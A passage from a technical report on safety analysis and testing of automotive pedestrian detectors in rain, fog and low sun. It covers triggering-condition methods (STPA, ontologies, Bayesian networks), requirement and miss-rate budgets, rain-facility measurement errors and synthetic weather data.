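|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hides the sign, clear day | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Same ambulance, rain in darkness | about 0 | 12.55 m |
| Same ambulance, rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, cloud, rain, fog and darkness | about 0 | 11–12 m |
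| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun ahead and just below the horizon | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, sun 10 degrees above the horizon | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues present several of these cases as failures under compound conditions, but the ambulance causes most of the delay in the first four. Detection is already too late on a clear day, and the weather delays it by only another 1 to 2.5 metres. With the altered sign, their "severe sun glare" does not change the confidence at the stopping distance, but dense fog with a low sun reduces it from 0.40 to 0.02. Showing that this combination is worse than either dense fog or low sun alone would require testing the same sign under each condition separately.

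The study uses the dry-road stopping distance in every run, which understates the danger of rain. Its formula gives roughly twice that distance, about 51 metres, for a wet road with poor grip.

NIST's real-vehicle tests confirm the effect of obstruction, but they did not include rain, fog or glare. NIST drove a car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person. At 10 mph, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 some 10 metres from the sign, then recovered. At 25 mph, the detectors did not respond until the car was inside its stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's simulated weather is simplified. A stop sign is also flat and standardised, so it may be easier or harder to detect in fog than a person.

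Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes unmanageable. Five weather and sun settings at three levels each, with four degrees of obstruction, require 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs, and three levels are too few to locate the point at which a detector begins to fail.

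## Finding the conditions that matter and setting a requirement for each

Developers can't test every combination of rain, fog, light and dirt, so they have to decide which conditions matter for their system before they design the tests. ISO 21448 covers this decision in Clause 7. The decision also determines what they can require of the detector, because nobody can test whether it "works in bad weather" until someone has specified the weather, the distance and the tolerable number of misses.

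### Searching from the sensor and from the street

The 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 describes two parallel ways to look for triggering conditions, and *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) uses both. Analysts can start from the known limits of each component and ask what could exceed them. They can also start from the surroundings and ask how each attribute, such as rain, road surface or sun angle, could affect the system.

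The two approaches give different results for the example car. Starting from the camera's limits leads to low sun, oncoming headlights and sunlight reflected off a wet road, because the camera's pixels have a maximum value. It also leads to the exit of a tunnel at noon, because the exposure control needs time to adapt. A list of bad weather would probably not include the tunnel exit, because noon sunshine is not bad weather. But the list does lead to the longer stopping distance on a wet road, which is unrelated to the camera's limits.

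To judge a condition, the analysts need to know how early the detector has to report a pedestrian. The 15 metres used so far assumed a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 9 m/s², which is a good stop. A requirement also has to hold for a car with worn tyres. Suppose the developers plan with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one (illustrative figures). From 50 km/h, the car then needs

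13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 8) ≈ 19 metres on a dry road and

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 5) ≈ 26 metres on a wet one.

In fog, the extra 7 metres also reduce contrast. When visibility is 50 metres, a pedestrian's contrast falls to about 32% of its clear-air value at 19 metres and about 21% at 26 metres.

Analysts also have to combine conditions. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) review 51 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* and mention a method that uses combinatorial testing to choose scenarios. In its simplest form, combinatorial testing requires every pair of settings to occur together at least once. Five attributes with three settings each have 243 combinations, but 11 well-chosen ones contain every pair. Testing only those 11 can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and a dark coat. Patel and colleagues also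 note that the method depends on expert knowledge, so someone still has to choose the right attributes.

The analysts then estimate how the car would respond to each condition and judge whether that response is acceptable. Becker and colleagues keep a hazardous event in the analysis if it could injure someone and the people involved could not easily avoid it. At this stage, they do not rate how often the event happens. By that rule, the example car's developers cannot drop low sun from the list just because it accounts for 3% of encounters.

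Part of the resulting record could look like this, again with illustrative figures.

| Condition | Limit behind it | Expected response at 50 km/h | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind the pedestrian | Pixels saturate | Detection at 9 m, 19 m needed | Not acceptable |
| Light shower, wet road | Specification assumes dry asphalt | Detection at 18 m, 26 m needed | Not acceptable |
| Tunnel exit at noon | Exposure control takes time to adapt | Unknown | Measure first |
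| Overcast day, dry road | None found | Detection at 40 m, 19 m needed | Acceptable |

The acceptable entries belong in the record too, together with the reason, so that someone can check them again when the system changes.

### An analysis with 81 triggering events

Becker and colleagues analysed a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur" for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The system keeps its lane and changes lanes by itself, using a camera, a radar, GPS and maps. Without running simulations or tests, they identified four hazards at vehicle level. They found 59 triggering events (the term used in 2019) that came from the limits of sensors, algorithms and the system as a whole, and 22 that came from the driver's mistakes or the design of the controls and displays. They proposed 126 measures in response.

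Few of the events on this list concern weather or light. Ten of the 59 events concern the camera, and only one of those covers reduced visibility from weather or low lighting. Others concern reflections and shadows, black ice that the camera cannot detect, and a film of water on the radar antenna. In one event for the whole system, which seems especially relevant to weather, conditions change so suddenly that the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain sooner than expected.

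A single entry for all weather and darkness is too coarse for setting requirements. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the same detector lost 10% of its score for detecting people in fog but 35% at night. Becker and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the 2019 document, which does not specify how detailed a triggering event should be. One of its examples is broad ("special road conditions" that produce radar echoes), and another is narrow (heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors). Becker and colleagues suggest either refining the broad events immediately or adding the detail later, when constructing test scenarios.

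For weather and light, it makes sense to split an entry wherever the physical cause or the likely remedy changes. Raindrops in the air and raindrops on the lens need separate entries because a wiper helps only with the drops on the lens. Rain at 13 mm/h and 14 mm/h can share an entry because a test can vary the intensity within it.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Becker and colleagues searched from the surroundings using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, sensors and actuators, with the human driver as one of the controllers. They look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation and then work out what could cause each one. For the example car, one unsafe control action is requesting braking too late while a pedestrian is in the car's path. This could happen if low sun delays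 the detector's report. It could also happen if the controller waits for three consecutive detections and drops on the lens keep interrupting the sequence, even though the detector finds the pedestrian in most images.

The second cause shows STPA's main strength, which is finding problems that arise between components. Analysts can also use the same analysis for ISO 26262, assigning causes that involve electronic failures to functional safety and the rest to SOTIF.

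STPA depends heavily on which situations the analysts think of. To prompt them, Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables in 41 subcategories. They drew on an existing classification of operating conditions, an annex of the 2019 document and the coding manuals of the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, the US database of fatal crashes. The crash variables included crosswinds, which led the analysts to ask what happens when a camera cannot detect wind or black ice. They proposed comparing the car's planned path with its actual path.

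However, crash records are a biased source of ideas about which conditions might affect a camera. They mostly describe conditions that are difficult for human drivers, so they can miss ones that hardly bother a human, such as a single drop of water in front of a lens.

### Ontologies

An ontology is a structured list of concepts, their properties and the relationships between them. Xing and colleagues built one ontology of things in the traffic environment and another of the stages of perception. The first separates objects the car must react to, such as pedestrians, from things it should ignore, such as leaves, and from changes to the whole environment, such as rain and sunlight. For example, the second divides lidar perception into sending, propagating, reflecting and receiving the signal, followed by recognition.

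Analysts cross the two lists in a matrix. In each cell, they assume the worst plausible value of a property and rate how strongly it would affect a stage of perception. For instance, rain on the sensor obstructs sending and receiving, while rain in the air affects propagation. A serious effect becomes a candidate triggering condition. Analysts rate each candidate on two scales from 1 to 4, one for how likely the worst case is and one for how critical the perception error would be. The matrix makes them consider combinations they might otherwise skip.

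Xing and colleagues applied the method to their own automated road sweeper, which used a camera to detect people and two lidars to detect kerbs and other obstacles. They identified 87 candidate conditions from seven sources, including pedestrians, leaves, light and rain. They tested 20 on a campus road, and 15 caused unexpected behaviour. Two of the 15 led to near collisions in which the safety driver intervened, six to risky behaviour, five to hesitant braking and two to harmless errors.

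Six of the 20 tests concerned light or the state of a sensor's surface.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall | Risky behaviour |
| Streetlamp behind a pedestrian at night | No effect reported |
| Leaves on the camera | Risky behaviour |
| Water drops on the camera | Hesitant braking |
| Leaves on the lidar | No effect reported |
| Water drops on the lidar | Near collision |

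The sunlight case closely resembles the example car's collision. The camera did not recognise the pedestrian, but the lidar detected something and the sweeper treated it as a stationary obstacle, so the sweeper steered around the person when it should have stopped and waited. With leaves on the camera, the sweeper kept driving normally because it had no effective way to check whether the sensor was still usable.

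These results show that the method can find real problems, but not how many it misses. The team chose the 20 conditions as typical examples, so the 75% success rate cannot be generalized to the other 67. No experts analysed the same vehicle without the ontology for comparison. The seven sources did not include fog or snow, so neither could appear among the 87 conditions. Xing and colleagues also leave open how to turn a phrase such as "water droplets cover the camera" into the measurable quantity that a requirement needs.

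### Bayesian networks checked against data

Expert lists give little information about how much each condition matters. To find this out, Adee (2023) combines expert knowledge with recorded data in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis written with support from Bosch. Experts draw a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities come from the data. In Adee's case study of vehicle detection with lidar, the network links missed vehicles to factors such as weather, reflections and whether another object hides part of the vehicle.

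The arrows matter because weather and light often occur together. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of images with rain by day and 6% with rain at night, but 80% of the rain images come from night drives. The observed miss rate in rain is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%. If night makes up only 30% of all driving, the rate with that normal mix of light is

Σ P(miss | rain, light) × P(light) = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%.

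Darkness therefore caused part of the apparent effect of rain. A team that overlooked this might spend its money on rain images when it needed night images. The correction works only if the experts thought to include light in the network.

Adee adds statistical hypothesis tests to find conditions that the experts left out. Suppose the network predicts a 2% miss rate for the pedestrian detector in a certain kind of scene, but the detector misses 11 pedestrians in 200 independent images, where 4 would be expected. If the prediction is right, the probability of 11 or more misses is about 0.25%, so something else may be causing them and an engineer should look at the images. In Adee's case study, this search added traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition.

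A low probability does not prove that there is a new condition, because an engineer who tests 1,000 kinds of scene should expect two or three results this extreme by chance. Label errors can also look like detector errors, and Adee lists them as a possible explanation for a suspicious scene. The thesis also lists rare events and the supply of labelled data as limitations. Both affect low sun, which is rare and labelled in few datasets.

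### Records from the road

Accidents, test drives and disengagements (when an automated system gives up control or a person takes it) can reveal conditions that nobody had listed. Experts interviewed by Becker and colleagues said that road testing depends on chance, but that once a drive reveals a new kind of scenario, engineers can create variations of it in simulation. Road data also show how often each condition occurs, which STPA and ontologies cannot show.

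The example car has no disengagements because a human always drives it. The closest equivalent is the driver braking hard for a pedestrian the detector has not reported. This happens far more often than a collision, and the car could record it automatically. But if neither the driver nor the detector notices the pedestrian, and the pedestrian jumps back, nothing triggers a recording. This is particularly likely in low sun, which can dazzle both the driver and the camera.

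| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Problems between components, wrong assumptions in the specification | Physical effects that the analysts do not know |
| Ontology | Overlooked combinations of known sources and stages of perception | Sources that nobody entered |
| Bayesian network with data | How much each factor matters, unexplained groups of misses | Rare or unlabelled conditions |
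| Field records | Conditions that nobody imagined, and their frequency | Misses that trigger no recording |

The methods complement one another, and no published comparison on the same vehicle seems to justify using only one. For a small team working on the pedestrian detector, building an ontology and then checking it against recorded data is probably the best way to start. STPA becomes more useful as the number of sensors and controllers grows.

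### Turning low sun into a requirement

The developers turn to ISO/PAS 8800 once they know which conditions the detector has to handle. In ISO's August 2024 draft, Clause 9 has headings for refining the definition of the input space, restricting AI output insufficiencies, and designing metrics, measurements and thresholds. The developers of the example car can follow the same order.

Refining the input space means replacing a term such as "low sun" with a measurable definition. The developers could define it as a sun between 0 and 10 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the camera's viewing direction, with no cloud or building in front of it. Software can calculate both angles from the time, position and heading of a recording and use them to find candidate images, but it still has to check for clouds and buildings. For rain, the definition needs to include both the intensity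 and the condition of the road surface, because a road stays wet after the rain has stopped.

The metric is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the detector has not reported by the time they reach the required distance. That distance is 19 metres on a dry road and 26 metres on a wet one. A detector that first reports every pedestrian at 20 metres would therefore have a miss rate of 0% on a dry road and 100% on a wet one.

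*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper by Qualcomm engineers, derives requirements for a module that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. Light to moderate rain or fog must reduce the module's accuracy by less than 1%, and accuracy must differ by no more than 2% between dry and wet roads. The module must also be correct at least 99% of the time by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

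These requirements are usefully specific enough to criticise, and the engineers present them only as a proof of concept. "Light to moderate rain" has no value in millimetres per hour, so two testers could reach different verdicts on the same module. The reliability requirement also does not define what counts as one classification. Another requirement is that the module calculate its confidence at least five times per second. If each calculation counts, ten hours at that rate contain 180,000 classifications, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the other half of the reliability requirement allows only one. The two halves would be more consistent if a long run of wrong outputs counted as a single error, but the requirement would need to define errors that way.

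A limit on lost accuracy would be dangerous for the pedestrian detector. Suppose its miss rate is 0.03% on a clear day and 1% in low sun. Its accuracy falls by 0.97 percentage points, from 99.97% to 99%, so it would pass a limit of 1 percentage point even though it misses about 33 times as many pedestrians. For rare errors, the requirement should limit the miss rate itself.

A usable requirement for the example car could read: "With the sun 0 to 10 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the viewing direction, on a dry road, the detector shall report a pedestrian in the car's path at 19 metres or more in all but 3 of 1,000 encounters." The limit of 3 in 1,000 still needs a justification, which depends on the risk budget below.

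### Requirements for the data

Each AI safety requirement needs corresponding data requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises traceability in both directions, from a safety requirement to the data that supports it and from a dataset back to the requirement. If someone later removes images from a dataset, developers can use this link to find which safety requirement may no longer be supported.

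For low sun, the dataset requirements could include the following:

- The images cover the whole range of sun angles in the definition, including the edges, and record the angles for each image.
- Pedestrians appear at distances from about 10 to 40 metres, in light and dark clothing, on dry and wet roads.
- Some images have dust or water on the windscreen.
- No street or drive appears in both the training data and the test data.

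The labels need their own requirement. If the sky is so overexposed that a person labelling the image cannot see a pedestrian, they will not draw a box, and the detector's miss will count as correct. Developers can avoid this by taking the pedestrian's position from a second sensor, or from earlier and later images in the same recording. How many encounters they need for each condition is a separate statistical question.

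The August 2024 draft has separate headings for the safety analysis of datasets and for developing dataset requirements. In the analysis, the developers would ask why low-sun images are scarce. The recording drives may have run from nine to five in summer, when the sun is rarely below 10 degrees. In that case, more driving on the same schedule would not fix the dataset, but a few weeks of driving on winter afternoons might.

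Even with good data, the detector may meet its requirement in only part of the input space. In that case, the duty to report upwards that Hawkins describes applies. A useful report would be more specific than "low sun is difficult". It would state, for example, that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians when the sun is below 10 degrees and within 30 degrees of the viewing direction, that the sun is in this position in about 3% of encounters, and that the recordings from 19 metres contain too little contrast for retraining to help. The vehicle's developers can then decide whether to remove the condition from the function's domain or change the car.

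### A budget for missed pedestrians

The acceptable miss rate has to come from the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* uses a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. Suppose the example car meets one pedestrian per 1,000 kilometres whom only the automatic brake can save. The tolerable miss rate is then

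(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/1,000) = 0.001,

or one in a thousand such encounters. This assumes that every miss causes a collision and that nothing else in the braking system fails.

The developers then measure the miss rate for each condition in testing and weight it by how often the condition occurs. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Misses per million encounters | Share of misses |
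|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.0003 | 210 | 22% |
| Dry night | 15% | 0.0015 | 225 | 23% |
| Rain | 12% | 0.002 | 240 | 25% |
| Low sun | 3% | 0.01 | 300 | 31% |
| All conditions | 100% | 0.000975 | 975 | |

The overall miss rate is Σ wᵢmᵢ = 0.000975, where wᵢ is the share of encounters in condition i and mᵢ is the miss rate in that condition. The detector meets its target of 0.001, but its miss rate in low sun is ten times the target. Low sun accounts for 31% of the misses but only 3% of the encounters. The miss rates in rain and on dry nights are also above 0.001, so the detector meets the target only because most encounters happen on clear days.

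### Should every condition have its own limit?

The main argument for using only the weighted total is that it measures the same thing as the acceptance criterion. A criterion such as "one accident per X km" covers accidents in any weather, and a collision in rain does as much harm as one in sunshine. Limits for each condition can also lead to more injuries. Suppose the same money could prevent 150 missed pedestrians per million encounters at night or 100 in low sun. A team that has met its night limit but not its low-sun limit would spend the money on low sun, leaving 50 more pedestrians per million encounters undetected.

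The strictness of separate limits also depends on how the developers divide the conditions. If they replace a limit of 0.001 for "rain" with the same limit for each of "rain by day" and "rain at night", the requirement becomes stricter. Dividing the rain more finely does not change the weighted total.

But the weighted total is reliable only if its weights are. If low sun makes up 3.3% of encounters instead of 3%, with correspondingly fewer on clear days, the total exceeds the 0.001 target. Someone who drives west every evening may have low sun in 15% of encounters, which raises the total for that driver to about 0.0021, more than twice the target. Even a correct fleet average would be a poor estimate of the risk to pedestrians on that driver's route.

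The weights may also describe the wrong encounters. The automatic brake matters when the driver has not braked, and drivers are more likely to miss a pedestrian when the sun dazzles them. If they fail to brake three times as often in low sun as in the other conditions, low sun's share of the critical encounters rises from 3% to 8.5%. The miss rate in these encounters is then

(0.00021 + 0.000225 + 0.00024 + 3 × 0.0003)/1.06 ≈ 0.0015.

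The detector would fail its target by about half, and low sun would cause 57% of the misses. The developers could get the weights for all encounters exactly right and still approve a system that does not meet the criterion.

In a weighted total, improvements in easy conditions can also offset failures in difficult ones. If the developers reduce the miss rate on clear days from 0.0003 to 0.0001, the miss rate in low sun can rise from 0.01 to more than 0.014, putting pedestrians in greater danger, without increasing the total in the test report.

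A requirement on the total alone can also undermine the duty to report upwards. If the only requirement is a total of 0.001, the detector meets it, and its developers can claim that it doesn't fail in any part of the input space. The vehicle's developers may then never learn about the low sun. The duty works properly only if the requirement applies to each condition separately.

These objections are reasons to add limits for individual conditions, but the weighted total should stay because it connects the detector to the acceptance criterion. The limits can differ from one another and be looser than the overall target. For the example car, the developers could require a weighted total of at most 0.001 and a miss rate of at most 0.003 in any one condition. Rain and dry nights would pass, but low sun would clearly fail. If they reduced the low-sun rate to 0.003, the total would fall to 0.000765,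 and low sun could make up almost 12% of encounters before the total exceeded the target. The limit therefore also protects against wrong weights. The Qualcomm engineers' example similarly limits both the differences between conditions and the number of events per kilometre.

Averaging can also hide a problem within a single condition. The miss rate of 0.002 in rain could be an average of 0.001 by day, in 8% of encounters, and 0.004 at night, in 4%. Rain overall would then meet the limit of 0.003 even though rain at night exceeded it. The developers should therefore check whether the miss rate varies within each condition for a physical reason, such as darkness or drops on the lens, and set separate limits where it does. They cannot keep subdividing conditions indefinitely, because each division leaves fewer encounters with which to measure the miss rate.

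## Producing test data for bad weather and poor light

To test the detector against a limit for rain or low sun, the developers need data showing pedestrians in those conditions. They can record in real weather, record in artificial rain and fog at a test facility, use a formula to add weather effects to clear-weather recordings, edit photographs with a generative model, or simulate the whole scene. The cost entries below are rough rankings because few projects publish what they spent.

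| Source | Cost | Control over severity | Ground truth | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road recordings | High, with long waits for rare conditions | None, but instruments can measure it | Hand-drawn labels, weakest where the pedestrian is hard to see | Extreme and rare conditions |
| Rain and fog facilities | High per day, but no waiting | Adjustable, but uneven across the site | Very good, with targets at surveyed positions | Spray from traffic, real people's behaviour, wind if indoors |
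| Synthetic corruption | Low | Exact within the formula | Carries over from the clear recording | Wet-road reflections, spray, changed behaviour, often drops on the lens |
| Generative editing | Low, plus manual checks | Poor, because the input is a sentence | Carries over unless the model alters or removes a pedestrian | A known severity, consistent physics, changed behaviour |
| Full simulation | High to build, low per scene | Exact in the simulator's own units | Comes with the scene | Whatever nobody has modelled, often spray and drops on the lens |

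### Recording real weather

Road recordings are the only source that includes every effect of the weather by default, such as people putting up umbrellas and hurrying across the road, spray from lorries, and drops running down the windscreen. But testers can't produce heavy rain on demand. Halder (2019), in *Physics Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, pointed out that no labelled dataset existed with all its images taken in rainfall of 100 mm/h, and that capturing one would be prohibitive.

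Most recordings also do not include a measurement of how severe the weather was. *RainSense* (2025), a dataset by Xia and others, is an exception, with 728 groups of recordings of a dummy 20 or 40 metres from the sensors in natural rain of known intensity. In heavy rain, the camera images blurred and the lidar returns became sparse and weak, while the radar signal hardly changed. However, the dataset only covers intensities up to 20 mm/h, and the dummy does not reproduce pedestrian behaviour in rain, such as hurrying or carrying an umbrella. *Environmental Conditions in Lidar and Radar Data* describes a similar long-term experiment with a stationary lidar and reference measurements of fog, rain, snow and direct sunlight.

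A weather station beside the test track does not reliably measure how hard it is raining on the pedestrian. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* (2026), which describes British sensor tests, calls measuring the weather one of the programme's biggest challenges because conditions vary so much within a short time and across a small site.

Low sun is much easier to arrange than rain. The developers of the example car can calculate when the sun will be below 10 degrees and in line with a test track, and put a dummy there on a clear day. At 50 degrees north, they have about an hour and a half on a late-December afternoon. This costs little and uses the real camera with the real sun, so they have little reason to rely on synthetic glare for the condition in which the car failed.

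### Rain and fog facilities

Artificial rain tests are repeatable and use real water and a real sensor, but the facilities are small compared with a road. CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, has an indoor rain area of 50 by 4 metres. *Test Sites* gives a width of 5.5 metres and a height of 2.2 metres for PAVIN, the 30-metre chamber in Clermont-Ferrand where Montalban and colleagues tested their lidars. The Digitrans outdoor plant in *The Rain Test Domain* (2025) wets 600 square metres. The example car needs to detect a pedestrian at 26 metres on a wet road. That distance just fits into PAVIN, where the farthest target position is 28 metres from the sensors. A car approaching at 50 km/h does not fit, so most of these tests use a stationary vehicle. Stationary tests leave out spray and the airflow that moves drops across a windscreen.

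In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (2025), Fadl, Schön and colleagues recorded a pedestrian dummy, a car and a ball in CARISSMA's indoor hall. They placed the targets at ten distances from 5 to 50 metres and tested five rain intensities from 20 to 100 mm/h at each distance. For fog, they filled the hall until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recorded for around ten minutes as visibility rose to 100 metres. The wet floor produced realistic reflections, but the hall had no wind or dust.

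Fadl and colleagues ran two detectors on these images and compared their confidence scores for the dummy. At 40 metres in the heaviest rain, YOLO11 did not detect the dummy, while DETR detected it with a confidence of 0.87. They tested only one dummy in one set of clothes, and the 20 images they chose from each rain sequence were nearly identical, so they do not count as 20 separate encounters.

Fog in a hall is hard to label precisely because it drifts when it touches cold walls and floors, which makes the visibility readings fluctuate. Fadl and colleagues recommend using images from at least 30 consecutive seconds, but this may not remove the whole problem. With a measured visibility of 10 metres and the dummy 10 metres away, only about 5% of the dummy's contrast should have remained, yet YOLO11 still detected it with a confidence of 0.83. The dummy may have stood out strongly to begin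 with, and the fog along the line of sight may have been thinner than at the meter.

### When 50 mm/h means 31

Rain settings can be very inaccurate. ROADVIEW, an EU project on automated driving in extreme weather, measured the rain at CARISSMA's outdoor field and at PAVIN. The figures below come from its 2024 report *Reference Dataset of Measured Weather Characteristics*, as cited by Xia and colleagues. The EU's record of the project, CORDIS's *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*, lists the report as a deliverable.

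| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured mean (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA outdoor | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA outdoor | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA outdoor | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A test at "50 mm/h" therefore had 25% more rain at PAVIN than at CARISSMA. If the example car's developers tested only at CARISSMA's 25 mm/h setting and claimed that the detector works in rain up to 25 mm/h, they would have no evidence for the claim above about 17 mm/h.

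The settings differ from the measurements partly because of how the facilities define them. PAVIN divides the flow of water at the pump by the area it is meant to cover. This gives an average that cannot reveal a peak under a nozzle or water that lands elsewhere. CARISSMA's outdoor field uses 20 sprinklers, which its operators spread over 112 metres for 10 mm/h and concentrate on 28 metres for 50 mm/h. *Rain Validation*, which documents the field's rain measurements, gives each rotating sprinkler a flow of 6.88 litres per minute and a semicircular reach of 9 metres. Spread evenly, that is

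(6.88 × 60) ÷ (π × 9²/2) ≈ 3.2 mm/h,

because one litre on one square metre is 1 mm of rain. The 10 mm/h setting therefore needs about three overlapping sprinklers, and wind can easily disturb the overlap.

*REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) includes a map of the rain at this setting. The intensity varied between 8 and 14 mm/h up to 80 metres from the sensors and fell below 2 mm/h beyond that. The project placed targets at 27, 55, 82 and 109 metres, so the two farthest stood in the lighter rain, but the sensors still had to measure them through 80 metres of heavier rain.

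Raisuddin and colleagues nevertheless state that the average intensities agree with the nominal values, which conflicts with the ROADVIEW figures. The choice of area to average over could explain part of the conflict. If the first 80 metres average 11 mm/h and the remaining 32 metres average 2 mm/h, the average over the whole field is 8.4 mm/h, close to the reported 8.7 mm/h. But the choice of area does not explain a shortfall of 38% at the highest setting, where the rain covers only 28 metres. Until someone reconciles the numbers, a developer who uses the field should measure the rain on the day of the test.

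Wrong settings can also distort the validation of a simulation. Raisuddin and colleagues added simulated drops to clear lidar scans at 10, 25 and 50 mm/h to compare them with the recordings at the same settings. If the recordings at "50" really contain 31 mm/h, the simulated rain is much heavier than the artificial rain it is compared with. A correct simulation would then seem to exaggerate the effect of rain, and one that understated the effect could look correct.

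### Measuring rain along a test path

Even the correct number of millimetres per hour does not fully describe rain, because the size of the drops also affects how much light they block. So does the speed at which they fall. For a rain rate R, drop diameter D and fall speed v, the share of light blocked per metre is proportional to

R/(D·v).

Xia and colleagues found that artificial rain contained many small, slow drops, probably because the nozzles broke the water into too fine a spray. Slow drops stay in the air longer, so more of them are in front of the camera at any moment. At the same rain rate, drops half as wide and half as fast as natural ones block four times as much light.

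Their method describes the rain between a sensor and its target with an equivalent rainfall, an uncertainty band and a score for how realistic the drops are. They tested it in a closed facility with the rain set to "drizzle". Under one group of three nozzles, they measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres with a disdrometer, which records the size and speed of falling drops. The points formed five parallel paths, from which they interpolated a sixth. Average rainfall along the paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Weihmayr and colleagues describe 16 mm/h as heavy rain, so the "drizzle" setting produced almost heavy rain on one path, about 2.5 times the rainfall on another path a metre or two away.

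At each point, Xia and colleagues sorted the drops into 32 classes of size and 32 of speed. They compared this grid with the average grid for natural rain of similar intensity, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou. The realism score rises with the similarity of the two grids and falls if the artificial rain contains drops that the natural rain lacks. The equivalent rainfall is then an average weighted by these scores:

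R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the rainfall at point i and wᵢ is its realism score. For example, if one point has 10 mm/h with a score of 0.6 and another has 16 mm/h with a score of 0.2, the equivalent rainfall is 11.5 mm/h, compared with a plain average of 13.

The uncertainty band starts as the standard error of this average. Xia and colleagues widen it if the path's realism is below a threshold. They widen it again if lidar readings of a dummy at 20 metres (the number of points and their reflectivity) fall outside the range that RainSense recorded in natural rain of the same intensity.

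| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI. Path II has more rain, but its drops are unrealistic. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy than it would in natural rain.

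The narrow bands describe only the uncertainty of the average rainfall, not how much it varied from point to point. On Path IV, the band is ±0.31 mm/h, while the standard deviation between points was about 1.9 mm/h. Even for the average, ±0.31 seems too narrow. With nine measured points, an ordinary standard error would be about 0.6 mm/h, but the band before widening was only 0.18. The method probably counts many interpolated positions as if they were separate measurements.

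*Rain Validation* calls the intensities from ROADVIEW's disdrometer unsuitable for artificial rain and instead uses the simpler method of collecting water over a known area for 30 minutes and weighing it. Xia and colleagues took their local intensities from a different model of disdrometer, which may work better. Weighing the water at a few of the 45 points would have been a simple way to check them.

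The ordinary measures of uniformity also favoured Paths IV and VI, so the elaborate method did not change the choice in this experiment. The elaborate method's main advantage is its reference to natural rain, but that reference ends at 20 mm/h and comes from a single city. The experiment covered only one setting in one facility. Xia and colleagues also did not check whether a camera responds on these paths as it does in natural rain, which is what matters for the example car.

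### Adding weather with a formula

Synthetic corruption starts from a clear recording and changes it according to a physical or statistical model. *Adverse Weather Kitti 360* adds snow, rain and fog to lidar scans from a German driving dataset and marks every point that the added weather affects. Halder rendered rain on ordinary street images at chosen intensities up to 200 mm/h. Each corrupted recording has a clear original with pedestrians in the same positions, so such data is useful for checking whether detections change.

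Labels for synthetic bad-weather images are often better than labels for real ones, because the annotator could see the pedestrian clearly. In very dense synthetic fog, a label may mark a pedestrian who is no longer visible in the image. Developers should keep these cases and count them as missed detections, because the car would still hit a pedestrian it failed to detect.

The formula changes only the effects it was written to include. An image of a street photographed in clear weather, with rain streaks added, still shows dry asphalt, sharp shadows and people walking without umbrellas. A detector could pass a test on such images and then fail on real ones because headlights reflect off the wet road.

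Facility recordings also have label problems. Raisuddin and colleagues labelled 9.2 billion lidar and radar points, mostly by rule. They labelled points inside a box around the pedestrian as "pedestrian" and unexplained points above the road as "rain". A raindrop inside the box is therefore labelled "pedestrian", which can distort tests of how well software removes rain.

### Editing photographs with a generative model

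A generative model can make a whole street scene look wet, changing both the road surface and the light. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) used a model that edits photographs from written instructions. For rain, they first asked what the scene would look like if it were raining a lot, then asked for raindrops on the camera lens. For fog, they asked for "dense fog" without specifying the visibility in metres.

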